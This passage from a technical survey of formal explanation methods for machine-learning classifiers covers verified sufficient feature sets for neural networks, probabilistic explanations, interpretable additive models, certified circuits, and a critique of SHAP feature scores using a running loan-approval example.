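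**Linear bounds.** For each rival class, FAME bounds the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. The prediction cannot change to that class while this difference stays below zero. To compute the bound, FAME replaces the graph of each ReLU unit with straight lines that enclose it. For example, if a unit's weighted sum z lies between −1 and 3, max(0, z) is at most ¾(z + 1). Combining these lines through all the layers gives a linear function of the pixels that is never below the true difference. This takes a pass through the network instead of a search over switch settings, but it overestimates how much the pixels can raise the difference.

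**A certificate for a batch.** In a linear function, the contributions of the pixels simply add up. Let bᵢ be the bound for rival class i at the instance itself, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that feature j can add to it. FAME can free a whole set S of features if

bᵢ + Σⱼ∈S cᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every rival class i.

In the scorecard version of the loan rule, applicant A has four points and needs three, so A can lose one and still have enough. Freeing the debt and the guarantor loses one point, so that batch passes. Freeing the debt and the job loses two, so that batch fails, and the certificate detects the mistake that separate checks missed.

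**Packing the batch.** Choosing the largest batch is a knapsack problem, in which one packs as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit. With two classes there is one limit, and taking the cheapest features first is optimal. With more classes, each rival sets its own limit and the problem is NP-hard. FAME uses a shortcut: it next frees the feature whose largest share of any limit is smallest. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with two rivals:

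| Feature | Cost against rival 1 (limit 10) | Cost against rival 2 (limit 20) | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| b | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| c | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME frees c and then a, with totals of 5 and 11. It cannot add b, because that would bring the total against rival 1 to 12. In a single round, the shortcut came within about nine features of the best possible batch on average and was roughly ten times as fast.

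The linear bounds are very loose if every pixel can change at once. FAME therefore computes them only for inputs that differ from the instance in at most m pixels. These bounds are enough to certify a batch of up to m pixels, since they cover every input obtained by changing only those pixels. FAME tries every value of m and frees the largest batch it finds. It then computes new bounds that allow the freed pixels and at most m others to change. These bounds are often tighter, so FAME may be able to free more pixels. When it cannot certify another batch, it tests the remaining pixels individually with the same kind of bounds.

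Computer scientists call this general strategy abstraction and refinement. They reason about a simplified model, built so that whatever they prove about it also holds for the original, and make it more precise when it is too crude to settle the question. In 2025 Shahaf Bassan and others applied this strategy to the network itself. They explained a smaller network whose sufficient sets are also sufficient for the original, and enlarged it step by step to shorten the explanation.

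FAME's set is sufficient, but it may include unnecessary pixels because the bounds are loose. An exact pass reduces it to a minimal set. FAME first runs quick searches for adversarial examples, which prove that some of the pixels are necessary. VeriX+ then checks the others with Marabou.

### What FAME achieved

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four networks. Of the 100 images per dataset, the averages include only those for which the network was not robust.

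| Network | Radius | VeriX+ alone | FAME without the exact pass | FAME with the exact pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 0.05 | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.05 | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.01 | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
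| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.01 | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

(A convolutional network applies the same small filter all over the image. In a fully connected one, every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer.)

On the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME found 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+ needed 185 seconds to find 338. The researchers report this as a 25-fold speedup, but FAME's set has not been proved minimal, as VeriX+'s has. With the exact pass included, FAME takes only a quarter less time than VeriX+. The pass did not shorten these explanations on average, so a user who needs only a guarantee that the features are sufficient can skip it.

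These networks are also tiny. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten units each, about as many units as the networks Ignatiev and colleagues explained over the whole input space in 2018.

The larger test used ResNet-2B, a network from the verification competition that sorts small colour CIFAR-10 photographs into ten kinds of object. It has five convolutional layers, about 6,000 ReLU units and just over 100,000 weights. VeriX+ with its exact verifier repeatedly ran out of time or memory. FAME's first round freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, but refinement raised this to 476, in about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor.

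Some of the averages that Boumazouza and colleagues report do not fit their method, in which later steps can only free more pixels. For the complete procedure on CIFAR-10, they give an average of 241 freed pixels, not 476. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, the average explanation grew from 243 features after one round to 333 after refinement. They explain neither discrepancy, but the averages may cover different images.

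Even in the better CIFAR-10 result, the explanation contains 548 pixels. The radius was 2/255, so the other pixels could change by only two of 255 brightness levels, which nobody would notice. The explanation is therefore of very little use for finding what in a photograph led the network to classify it as a ship. People can take in several hundred pixels more easily than a list of several hundred facts, because they can view the pixels as a picture. But the picture depends on the method. VeriX+ and FAME with the exact pass both return minimal sets for the fully connected digit network, but one set is a fifth smaller than the other.

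ResNet-2B is the largest network in any of these experiments, and Boumazouza and colleagues believe they were the first to produce formal explanations for such a complex architecture. A language model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, is roughly ten thousand times larger. Text also needs a different measure of distance, because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot change by 2/255. In 2021 Emanuele La Malfa and others allowed each word to be replaced only by one of its closest neighbours in meaning or use.

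### "Why not?" within a radius

Contrastive explanations of images can be even harder to read. In *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) list the features and search for the shortest initial stretch of the list that can change the class when its features are free to vary. The last feature in that stretch must belong to the explanation, and everything after it can stay fixed. The program then repeats the search on the features before it. When it tested 30 cut-off points at once, the program explained every test image on five networks, with average times ranging from 18 seconds to 16 minutes. When it tested one point at a time, it failed on every image for three of the networks, even with four hours per image.

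Average explanation sizes ranged from 66 to 572 features. The largest average comes from a digit network whose images have only 784 pixels. For this network, a digit's class can change if about 572 pixels all shift by up to 0.15, but not if any one of them stays fixed. The explanations are large largely because this radius is small, so many small changes have to combine to change the class. With a larger radius, a few of the same pixels might be enough.

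Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*. Explanations that guard against every other class tend to reflect whichever class is nearest. The nearest class to a stop sign may be "no passing", although mistaking the stop sign for a 60 km/h limit would be far more dangerous. Their program, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between "stop" and a rival class that the user names. It then finds how many of the top-ranked pixels can change by ε, with all the others fixed, before the verifier can no longer rule out that rival.

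This puts the computing time where the risk is. However, Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as a guarantee that the classification persists. Their basic condition only keeps "stop" ahead of the named rival, so a third class could still rank first.

### Networks that are easier to explain

A developer who has not yet trained the network has more options. One is to train it to output its own sufficient sets. Another is to choose an architecture that suits the verifier. A neural additive model has a separate small network fᵢ for each feature, and adds up their outputs:

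f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

With two classes, the sign of the total determines the predicted class. As with other additive models, ranking the features by the largest loss each could cause can give a smallest abductive explanation. But each loss depends on the lowest point of a neural network's curve, which is hard to compute exactly.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) avoids this because its method needs only the order of the losses. For each feature, a verifier checks whether the curve can fall below a certain value, and each answer halves the range in which the lowest point can lie. The checks stop when the ranges no longer overlap. For example, the order is clear if an applicant's largest possible loss is between 4 and 5 points for income, 1.5 and 2.5 for debt, and 0.5 and 1 for the job. A binary search then finds how many features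 to fix, starting with the one that has the largest possible loss. With 30 features, this search takes about five checks of the whole model.

On breast cancer data, the new method's explanations had 4 features on average and took 36 seconds, while the deletion algorithm's had more than 16 features and took over ten minutes. On FICO HELOC, a credit dataset, the new method was slower, taking 318 seconds compared with 146 or 250 for the deletion algorithm, depending on the order of the features. But its explanations were still shorter, with 5.6 features compared with 15.6 or 9.5.

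People usually interpret these models by plotting each curve from a sample of points. Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took only five to seven seconds per explanation, but samples can miss a narrow dip in a curve, and a verifier could confirm just 31% of the resulting explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on HELOC.

The drawback of this architecture is that features cannot interact. An additive model can represent the loan rule, as the scorecard does, but not the rule "income and job, or low debt and guarantor". That rule approves an applicant with only income and a job, and one with only low debt and a guarantor. It refuses an applicant with only income and low debt, and one with only a job and a guarantor. The two approved applicants have all four advantages between them, and so do the two refused applicants, so an additive model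 must give both pairs the same combined score. It therefore cannot place both approved applicants above the threshold and both refused applicants below it.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied additive models that also score groups of features together in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*. They partly settled the open question of how hard these models are to explain. Finding a smallest abductive explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for neural networks in general, even when group size is limited to some fixed number. That number may be larger than two, so models whose groups are all pairs could still be easier to explain.

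They also found two ways around the problem. If few of the groups overlap, a program can merge the overlapping ones into small, separate blocks and treat each block as one component. With these blocks, the additive method still finds a smallest explanation.

The other way is to use a stricter test of sufficiency, in which each component can take a different value for a feature it shares with others. Suppose a free feature appears in two components, which score −2 and 3 if its value is 0, and 3 and −2 if its value is 1. The real total is 1 in both cases, so the prediction does not change. The stricter test also allows −2 from both, a total of −4, and therefore rejects the set. Any set that passes is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary.

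Refaeli and colleagues compared both approaches with the deletion algorithm on nine datasets of ordinary records, using a radius of 0.1. The block method gave the smallest explanations on all nine and was the fastest on seven. On German credit data, it kept 31% of the features in under four minutes, while the deletion algorithm kept 55% or 66% and took at least 27 minutes. The stricter test was fastest on eight datasets but gave the smallest explanations on only four. For a lender whose form has a few dozen fields, a network of this kind is much more promising than an unrestricted one.

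### Guarantees about the inside of a network

Sufficient sets identify inputs but do not show how the network uses them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network do. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are units, filters or larger components. A circuit is a subgraph that they believe produces a particular behaviour. They test a circuit by patching, which means replacing the outputs of all other components with fixed values, such as zero or an average. The circuit passes if its result stays close to the full network's.

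Most such tests use a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to cover whole regions of inputs and defines two guarantees. An input-robust circuit stays within a tolerance δ of the network's output for every input within ε of a reference input. A patching-robust circuit stays within δ on the reference inputs, even when the components outside it take any values that inputs from a chosen region could produce.

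The input robustness check runs a copy of the circuit and the full network side by side on the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. The patching robustness check runs the network on a separate input and passes the outputs of its components outside the circuit to the copy.

Finding a minimal circuit is harder than finding a minimal set of features, because adding a component can break a working circuit. Suppose a network has to output the bit x₂. One component outputs x₂, two others each output x₁, and the network combines all three with exclusive-or, so the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any one component makes the output wrong, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it correct.

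The deletion algorithm needs only one pass over the features because sufficient sets are monotonic, but circuits may not be. Hadad and colleagues therefore repeat the pass until no single component can be removed. The number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components, and the resulting circuit may still contain a group of components that could be removed together. They also work out when monotonicity holds, and prove a duality between circuits and small "blocking" subgraphs that helps to find smaller circuits.

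In experiments on standard image networks from verification research, even arbitrarily small changes stopped circuits found by sampling from matching the network. The new method certifies its circuits against such changes. But the certificate shows only that a circuit reproduces the network's output, so people still have to work out what the circuit computes.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and others worked on compact proofs in 2024. They trained tiny transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers, and then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Running a model on every input always proves such a bound, but four numbers from 0 to 63 give 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works, for instance that it attends most to the largest number.

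The team tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds, so the length and tightness of a proof can be used to measure how much an account of a model explains. The main obstacle was that the models had many small errors with no pattern that a short proof could use. Such a proof has to assume the worst case for each error, and together these assumptions loosen the bound. FAME's linear bounds loosen in deeper networks for much the same reason.

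## Shorter explanations that hold with high probability

A single counterexample makes a set of features insufficient, even if no such person will ever apply, so explanations grow to rule out cases that hardly matter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an extreme example that works as a scorecard with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first feature is worth 1,000 points, each of the others is worth one, and approval requires 1,250 points. For an applicant who answers yes to everything, every abductive explanation has 251 features: the first and any 250 others. But if the other 999 answers were coin flips, about 500 would be yes, and the chance of fewer than 250 is far below one in a million, so the first feature alone is practically enough for approval.

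An explanation's length matters because people cannot keep many conditions in mind. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological research that puts the limit at four or five when the conditions interact.

### Allowing some counterexamples

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, proposed accepting a set of features if it keeps the prediction with at least a chosen probability δ. Given a distribution 𝒟 over inputs, X is a probabilistic sufficient set for the instance v if

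P(κ(z) = κ(v) | zᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) ≥ δ, where z is drawn from 𝒟.

This means that at least a share δ of random inputs that agree with v on X get the same prediction as v. If δ = 1 and every input has a nonzero probability, X is an ordinary sufficient set. Most of the theory assumes that each feature is independently yes or no with equal probability.

Under that assumption, fixing income alone preserves A's approval with probability 3/4, because the lender approves six of the eight possible applicants with sufficient income. If δ is 3/4, income alone is therefore enough for an explanation. It is also the only minimal set, because no set without income gives a probability above 1/2. This explanation replaces A's two abductive explanations, which have two features each, but it doesn't tell A that debt and the job also matter.

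### When a true fact lowers the probability

Probabilistic sufficiency is not monotone, as applicant B's case showed earlier: adding the unstable job to sufficient income lowers the chance of approval from 3/4 to 1/2. Adding low debt as well raises it to 1. The deletion algorithm can therefore go wrong. With δ = 3/4, it runs as follows:

| Feature released | Features still fixed | Chance of approval | Result |
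|---|---|---|---|
| income | debt, job, guarantor | 1/2 | keep income |
| debt | income, job, guarantor | 1/2 | keep debt |
| job | income, debt, guarantor | 1 | drop job |
| guarantor | income, debt | 1 | drop guarantor |

The algorithm returns {income, low debt}, although income alone would be enough. It kept low debt only to offset the unstable job, which it later dropped from the explanation.

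A second pass would catch this mistake. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents the one-pass version as a way to find "locally minimal" sets, from which no single feature can be removed, but B's case shows that one pass does not always find such a set.

Repeating the pass until nothing changes can still leave an explanation longer than necessary. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three features and δ = 5/8 in which no single feature can be removed, but all three can be removed together. The same numbers arise if a lender approves everyone except applicants with exactly two of three advantages. For an applicant with all three, fixing any two gives an approval probability of only 1/2, because the third may be missing. Fixing none gives 5/8.

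That lender's rule is perverse, but repeated passes are enough for more sensible rules. Arenas and colleagues proved this for monotone models, such as the loan rule, in which an extra advantage never turns an approval into a refusal. When explaining an approval, the algorithm can always drop the absence of an advantage, such as B's lack of a stable job, without lowering the probability. Once only advantages remain fixed, each one helps, so the usual argument for deletion applies again.

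### Why small sets are hard to find

Arenas and colleagues proved the result mentioned earlier, that finding a subset-minimal probabilistic sufficient set is NP-hard even for decision trees. A program can easily compute the probability for a given set of features by counting the inputs that follow each path. With A's income fixed, the lender's tree sends four applicants down the low-debt path, two down the path for high debt and a stable job, and two to a refusal, so the probability of approval is 6/8. Choosing the features is hard because removing one may help only if others are removed too. Arenas and colleagues also showed that finding a smallest set is hard at every fixed threshold.

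For neural networks, computing the probability is hard as well. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether some set of at most k features meets the probability threshold is NP^PP-complete for thresholds of at least 1/2 and below 1. The NP part comes from choosing among the sets, and the PP part comes from testing whether a large enough share of exponentially many inputs get the same prediction.

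Sampling nearly removes the second difficulty. Subercaseaux and colleagues use a standard bound under which about 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many features there are. Sampling leaves doubt only about sets whose probability is very close to the threshold.

Choosing the features stays hard even if the program may ignore those borderline sets. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d¹⁻ᵅ of the smallest, for d features and any α above zero. For small α, such a guarantee would be hardly better than returning every feature. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) extends the result to decision trees, assuming that satisfiability has no quasi-polynomial-time algorithm. The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 is much too slow to refute that assumption.

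### Methods that work in practice

These results rule out guarantees, but simple methods usually do well on real trees. Izza and colleagues trained decision trees on seven datasets and explained up to 500 decisions of each. They started with the features on the instance's path and tried to release the least important first. On every dataset and at every threshold, at least 96.4% of the resulting sets were subset-minimal, so the problem seen with B seems to be rare when features are released in a good order.

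How much shorter the explanations get varies a lot between datasets. On spam email, the average explanation shrank from 7.5 features to 3.8 at a threshold of 95% and 2.4 at 90%. On a letter-recognition dataset, the average only fell from 8.2 to 7.8, even at 90%. An SMT solver that searched for the smallest sets of features found only slightly shorter explanations, and took about two seconds per spam email instead of a hundredth of a second.

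Subercaseaux and colleagues found a method with a guarantee for linear models. If the free features are coin flips, a program can rank the features by how strongly each supports the decision, then fix them from the top, so it only has to find how many to fix. To avoid borderline cases, the program picks its probability threshold at random from a narrow band around the requested one. A random threshold is unlikely to fall almost exactly on one of the probabilities compared with it. A bank that advertises 95% can place the whole band above 95%, which makes it very unlikely to overstate the guarantee.

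A set of features explains less when the prediction is a number, because it doesn't show which features raised the number and which lowered it. Koriche and colleagues therefore replace the set with a short weighted sum that must equal the model's output for the instance. In their example, an interest rate of 8% is 11 points for a short credit history minus 3 points for a low debt ratio. They judge the sum by how much the model's output varies among inputs with the same total.

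Finding the sum with the smallest error of this kind is again NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so they minimize the sum's ordinary prediction error instead. They proved that the first error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the second, where k is the number of terms and a larger σ keeps the random inputs closer to the instance. With five terms, the factor is 32 if each feature of the random inputs is set by a coin flip and about 1.7 if each feature has only a 10% chance of changing, so the guarantee is useful mainly close to the instance.

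### Anchors, the sampling-based ancestor

Programmers could compute approximate rules of this kind before the theory existed. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a tool that needs only to run the model. It looks for a rule such as "sufficient income and low debt" whose precision, the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction, passes a chosen threshold. The tool estimates precision from random samples and adds conditions until the estimate is high enough, keeping several promising rules at each step. Koriche and colleagues point out that nothing limits the rule's length, since a rule that includes every feature always has perfect precision.

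In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people predicted what a model would do on inputs they had not seen. They did this with less effort and higher precision when they had anchors than when they had no explanation or linear explanations, which give each feature a weight. This is good evidence for rules as a format, because readers can see which cases a rule covers, but it does not show that the rules reach the precision the user requested.

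Izza and colleagues tested that on their decision trees, where they could compute precision exactly. They asked Anchors for 95% and gave it uniformly drawn data, to match the way they measured precision. It reached 95% on average on only one of the seven datasets. Four of them show the range:

| Dataset | Tests on the tree's path | Anchors: features | Anchors: precision | Deletion at 95%: features | Deletion at 95%: precision |
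|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgames | 6.6 | 3.6 | 97.3% | 4.0 | 98.1% |
| Adult income | 10.7 | 10.0 | 93.7% | 6.3 | 98.6% |
| Spam email | 8.5 | 28.0 | 65.3% | 3.8 | 96.5% |
| Texture | 6.6 | 17.5 | 31.6% | 5.4 | 99.4% |

On the spam data, Anchors took almost 14 minutes per explanation and returned 28 features on average, although the eight or nine tests on the tree's path would have guaranteed the prediction. The comparison favours deletion, which can use the tree's structure, while Anchors can only query the tree. Even so, a user who asks for 95% and gets 32% has been misled.

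When Anchors worked from the original training data instead, its precision was lower on five of the seven datasets. This is weaker evidence against Anchors, because the researchers still measured precision on inputs drawn uniformly, and a rule that holds for 95% of one population can hold for far less of another.

### The distribution can decide the answer

The probability that income alone keeps A's approval depends entirely on how often the other applicants have high debt and an unstable job:

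| How debt and the job vary | Chance of approval, given sufficient income |
|---|---|
| independently, each favourable half the time | 75% |
| independently, each differing from A's value 10% of the time | 99% |
| each favourable half the time, but always both or neither | 50% |
| independently, with low debt for 20% and a stable job for 30% | 44% |

At a threshold of 95%, income alone is sufficient only in the second row. That row uses the distribution of Koriche and colleagues, which favours inputs close to the instance. This distribution suits questions about small changes to A's form, but the figure is high partly because most of A's near neighbours also have two advantages. In the third row, each feature on its own is as common as in the first row, and only the link between the features differs.

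A bank customer who reads "95% of applicants like you were refused" will assume that the figure describes real applicants. The bank could calculate it from its records, which would preserve the links between features, but when there are many features, few past applicants match on any given set. Drawing each feature independently provides enough matches, but the applicants are invented and the links between features are lost. Either way, the bank has to disclose the distribution along with the percentage, or nobody can check the claim.

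### Which features matter across all decisions

Bassan and colleagues proved that averaging the score over all instances makes it monotone, which allows a greedy program to build a set one feature at a time. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) looked for the set of at most k features with the highest average score. This average is the chance that two random inputs agreeing on those features get the same prediction.

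The method relies on an identity for the score. An approval counts as +1 and a refusal as −1, and the decisions are averaged within each group of applicants who have the same values for the chosen features. If W is the average of the squares of these group averages over all applicants, the score is (1 + W)/2. For the loan rule with income as the only feature, the two group averages are 1/2 and −1, so W is 5/8 and the score is 0.813, as before.

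The program writes the classifier as a weighted sum of patterns, each involving a group of features. W is the sum of the squared weights of the patterns that use only the chosen features. The program queries the model to find the large weights, discards features with little influence, and tries every set of up to k of the remaining features. With high probability, the result is within a chosen error of the best set. The running time is polynomial in the total number of features but exponential in k.

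The method's advantage is clearest when features matter only in combination. Suppose a decision depends on whether the number of yeses among three answers is odd. Knowing only one or two of the answers reveals nothing about the decision, so a greedy program has no basis for picking any of them. On targets like this, the greedy method found the best set in 7 of 120 runs, while the new method found it in all 130.

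The new method is rarely necessary on ordinary data. On neural networks trained on nine real datasets, it found the best set of features in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method did so in 211, but the greedy method's score was never more than 0.018 below the best. On the datasets reported in detail, the new method took between 4 and 41 minutes to choose five features, while the greedy method took a fraction of a second.

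Koriche and Bounia also have to assume that features are independent. For a network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, the best three features were whether someone is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are under 25. Under the independence assumption, the score of 0.862 is partly an average over impossible cases in which someone is both over 31 and under 25.

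## Scoring features, and when the scores mislead

Most explanations people see in practice are lists of scores, one per feature. The best-known tool for producing them is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in a 2017 paper that had been cited more than 34,000 times by May 2025. Scores are attractive because, unlike a sufficient set, they seem to show how much each feature mattered. But a feature can matter in several senses, and readers of a SHAP chart seldom know which one the scores measure.

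### Dividing a decision among its features

SHAP borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a total among players. A game consists of the players and a function w that gives every group S a worth w(S). Suppose the players join one at a time in random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the group's worth changes when that player joins. With m players, it is

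φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · (w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S))

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out player i, and the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S joined before i. The Shapley value is the only rule with four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the worth of the full group minus that of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who always add the same amount get the same value.
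- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets 0.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, so are each player's values.

To apply the rule to a classifier, someone has to choose w. SHAP uses the model's expected output when the features in S keep their values in the instance and the others vary at random. If approval counts as 1, refusal counts as 0 and all 16 applicants are equally likely, the empty set is worth 3/8, the lender's overall approval rate. Fixing A's income raises this to 3/4, and adding low debt raises it to 1. The guarantor never adds anything, so it is enough to go through the six orders of the other three features:

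| Order of joining | Income adds | Low debt adds | Stable job adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, job | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| income, job, debt | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| debt, income, job | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| debt, job, income | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| job, income, debt | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| job, debt, income | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **Average** | **11/24** | **1/12** | **1/12** |

The scores add up to 5/8, the difference between A's certain approval (1) and the base rate of 3/8. They also look sensible, with income scoring by far the highest, debt and the job tied, and the guarantor at 0.

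### A decisive feature that scores zero

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) argues that such scores, even when exact, can rank features in the wrong order. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example, a small decision tree with three features. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, and the classes are the numbers 0, 1, 4 and 7. The tree outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. Of the six possible inputs where feature 1 is 0, four give 0, one gives 4 and one gives 7.

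The instance has the values (1, 1, 2), so the output is 1. Feature 1 alone guarantees that output, and no change to the other two can alter it. Feature 1 is therefore the only relevant feature, and {feature 1} is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one. The expected outputs are as follows:

| Features fixed | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 17/12 |
| feature 2 | 5/3 |
| feature 3 | 1/2 |
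| features 2 and 3 | 1/2 |
| feature 1, with or without others | 1 |

Feature 1 lowers the expected output by 5/12 if it joins first and by 2/3 if it joins after feature 2. It raises it by 1/2 if it joins after feature 3 or after both. The weights of these four cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so its score is

−5/36 − 4/36 + 3/36 + 6/36 = 0.

The two irrelevant features score 0.083 and −0.5. Someone who read these scores as importance would ignore the only feature that mattered.

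### Where the fault enters

Shapley's rule divided the total exactly as the four properties require. The scores mislead because w is an expected value, so it depends on how large the outputs are for inputs where feature 1 is 0, although those inputs have nothing to do with why this instance got a 1.

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) show that a model's designer can give an irrelevant feature any nonzero score without changing the explanation of the instance. Their model has two yes-or-no features and outputs 1 whenever the first is yes. Otherwise it outputs 1 + 2α if the second is yes and 1 − 6α if it is no, where α can be any number except 0. When both features are yes, the first alone decides the output but always scores 0, while the irrelevant second feature scores α.

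One simple remedy is to replace the model's output with 1 if it matches the prediction being explained and 0 otherwise. In the three-feature tree, feature 1 then scores 1/2 and the others score 0. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, tried this on six trees from earlier work on the problem. Ordinary SHAP gave some irrelevant feature a larger score than a relevant one in 43 of 112 instances, and the altered version never did.

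But if a model's only outputs are 0 and 1, the replacement changes nothing for an instance that the model classifies as 1. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in such models too, whatever the number of features.

### A game about sufficiency

The full fix is to use a game in which a set of features is worth 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only when it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Political scientists have measured voting power this way since 1954, by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

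For A, if the order is job, guarantor, income, debt, the credit goes to income, because the job and the guarantor are not sufficient until income joins them. Income completes a sufficient set in 16 of the 24 orders of four features, and debt and the job do so in four each. The corrected scores are 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0. (They differ from the share of abductive explanations that contain each feature, which was 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0.)

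Létoffé and colleagues proved that a feature's corrected score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Renaming the classes doesn't change the scores, which also work for classes that aren't numbers. A game based on whether a set of features is contrastive gives the same scores, so the features have the same ranking for "why?" and "why not?" questions.

The repair loses something, though, as applicant B shows:

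| B's features | SHAP score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| sufficient income | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| low debt | 7/24 | 1/2 |
| unstable job | −1/12 | 0 |
| no guarantor | 0 | 0 |

B's unstable job is irrelevant, but holding it fixed lowers the chance of approval unless low debt is held fixed too. The SHAP score reflects this effect, but corrected scores cannot because they are never negative.

### The case for the original scores

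The best defence of SHAP is that its scores measure how far each feature moves the expected output from the average, and a feature can do that without being part of any sufficient set.

A lender declines an applicant with sufficient income, high debt and an unstable job. The debt and the job guarantee the refusal, so income is irrelevant. If only one applicant in five has sufficient income, while debt and job are each still favourable half the time, income scores +0.33 and the other two score −0.24 each. Income ranks first by absolute size even though it is irrelevant. Its score is still informative to an applicant who sees the plus sign and knows what it means, because sufficient income was the only thing in their favour. The score misleads when the lender sorts the features by absolute size and calls the first one the main reason for the refusal.

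Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, found the same pattern in the published meningitis tree. The tree diagnoses meningitis in a patient who is over five, lives in a rural area and has neither vomiting nor petechiae (small spots under the skin that can be a sign of the disease). The absence of petechiae is irrelevant to that diagnosis but scores −0.143, while living in a rural area, which is relevant, scores only 0.045. The minus sign makes sense, since the tree is less likely to diagnose meningitis in patients without the spots.

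Huang and Marques-Silva reject the idea that the scores simply measure something else. They ask what useful meaning a score could have if it can be 0 for a decisive feature and largest for one that plays no part. They also quote the researchers who proposed these scores in 2010 and promised that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get 0. That promise was too broad, because the null-player property guarantees a 0 only for a feature that never changes the expected output, like the guarantor. An irrelevant feature may change it often. The objection therefore refutes the way people have advertised the scores, but not the scores as measures of shifts in an average. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) similarly notes that interpreting the scores as feature importance "remains ambiguous".

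Misleading scores also occur in published decision trees, which counts against another defence, that the counterexamples are contrived and rarely matter. Huang and Marques-Silva computed exact scores for every possible input to two published trees. An irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for 19.7% of inputs to the meningitis tree and 16.8% of inputs to a tree that judges whether watermelons are ripe. On five decision diagrams built from public datasets, the share of such inputs ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

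So the problem is not rare in small models. However, these percentages include trivial reversals between two tiny scores, and they treat all inputs as equally likely, which isn't true of real patients. Nobody knows how common the problem is in large models, because exact scores take too long to compute.

Supporters more often point to results. Létoffé and colleagues quote two researchers who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend its use by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its part in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. They are right, but a scientist who uses scores to pick hypotheses can tolerate some bad rankings because laboratory tests follow, while an applicant refused by a lender has no such test.

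### How far the rankings disagree

Marques-Silva and colleagues built a program called nuSHAP that estimates the corrected scores. It draws random orders of the features and counts how often each feature completes a sufficient set. With their settings, an estimate has a 98.5% probability of being within 0.0015 of the true value. To save time, the program tests sufficiency on a sample of inputs instead of the whole feature space. For a fair comparison with SHAP, they used the inputs that SHAP had generated as the sample.

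They compared the two tools' top five features on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that gives most weight to the first places:

| Dataset | Features | Average overlap | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.84 | under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Spam email | 57 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Adult income | 14 | 0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Connect Four positions | 42 | 0.21 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
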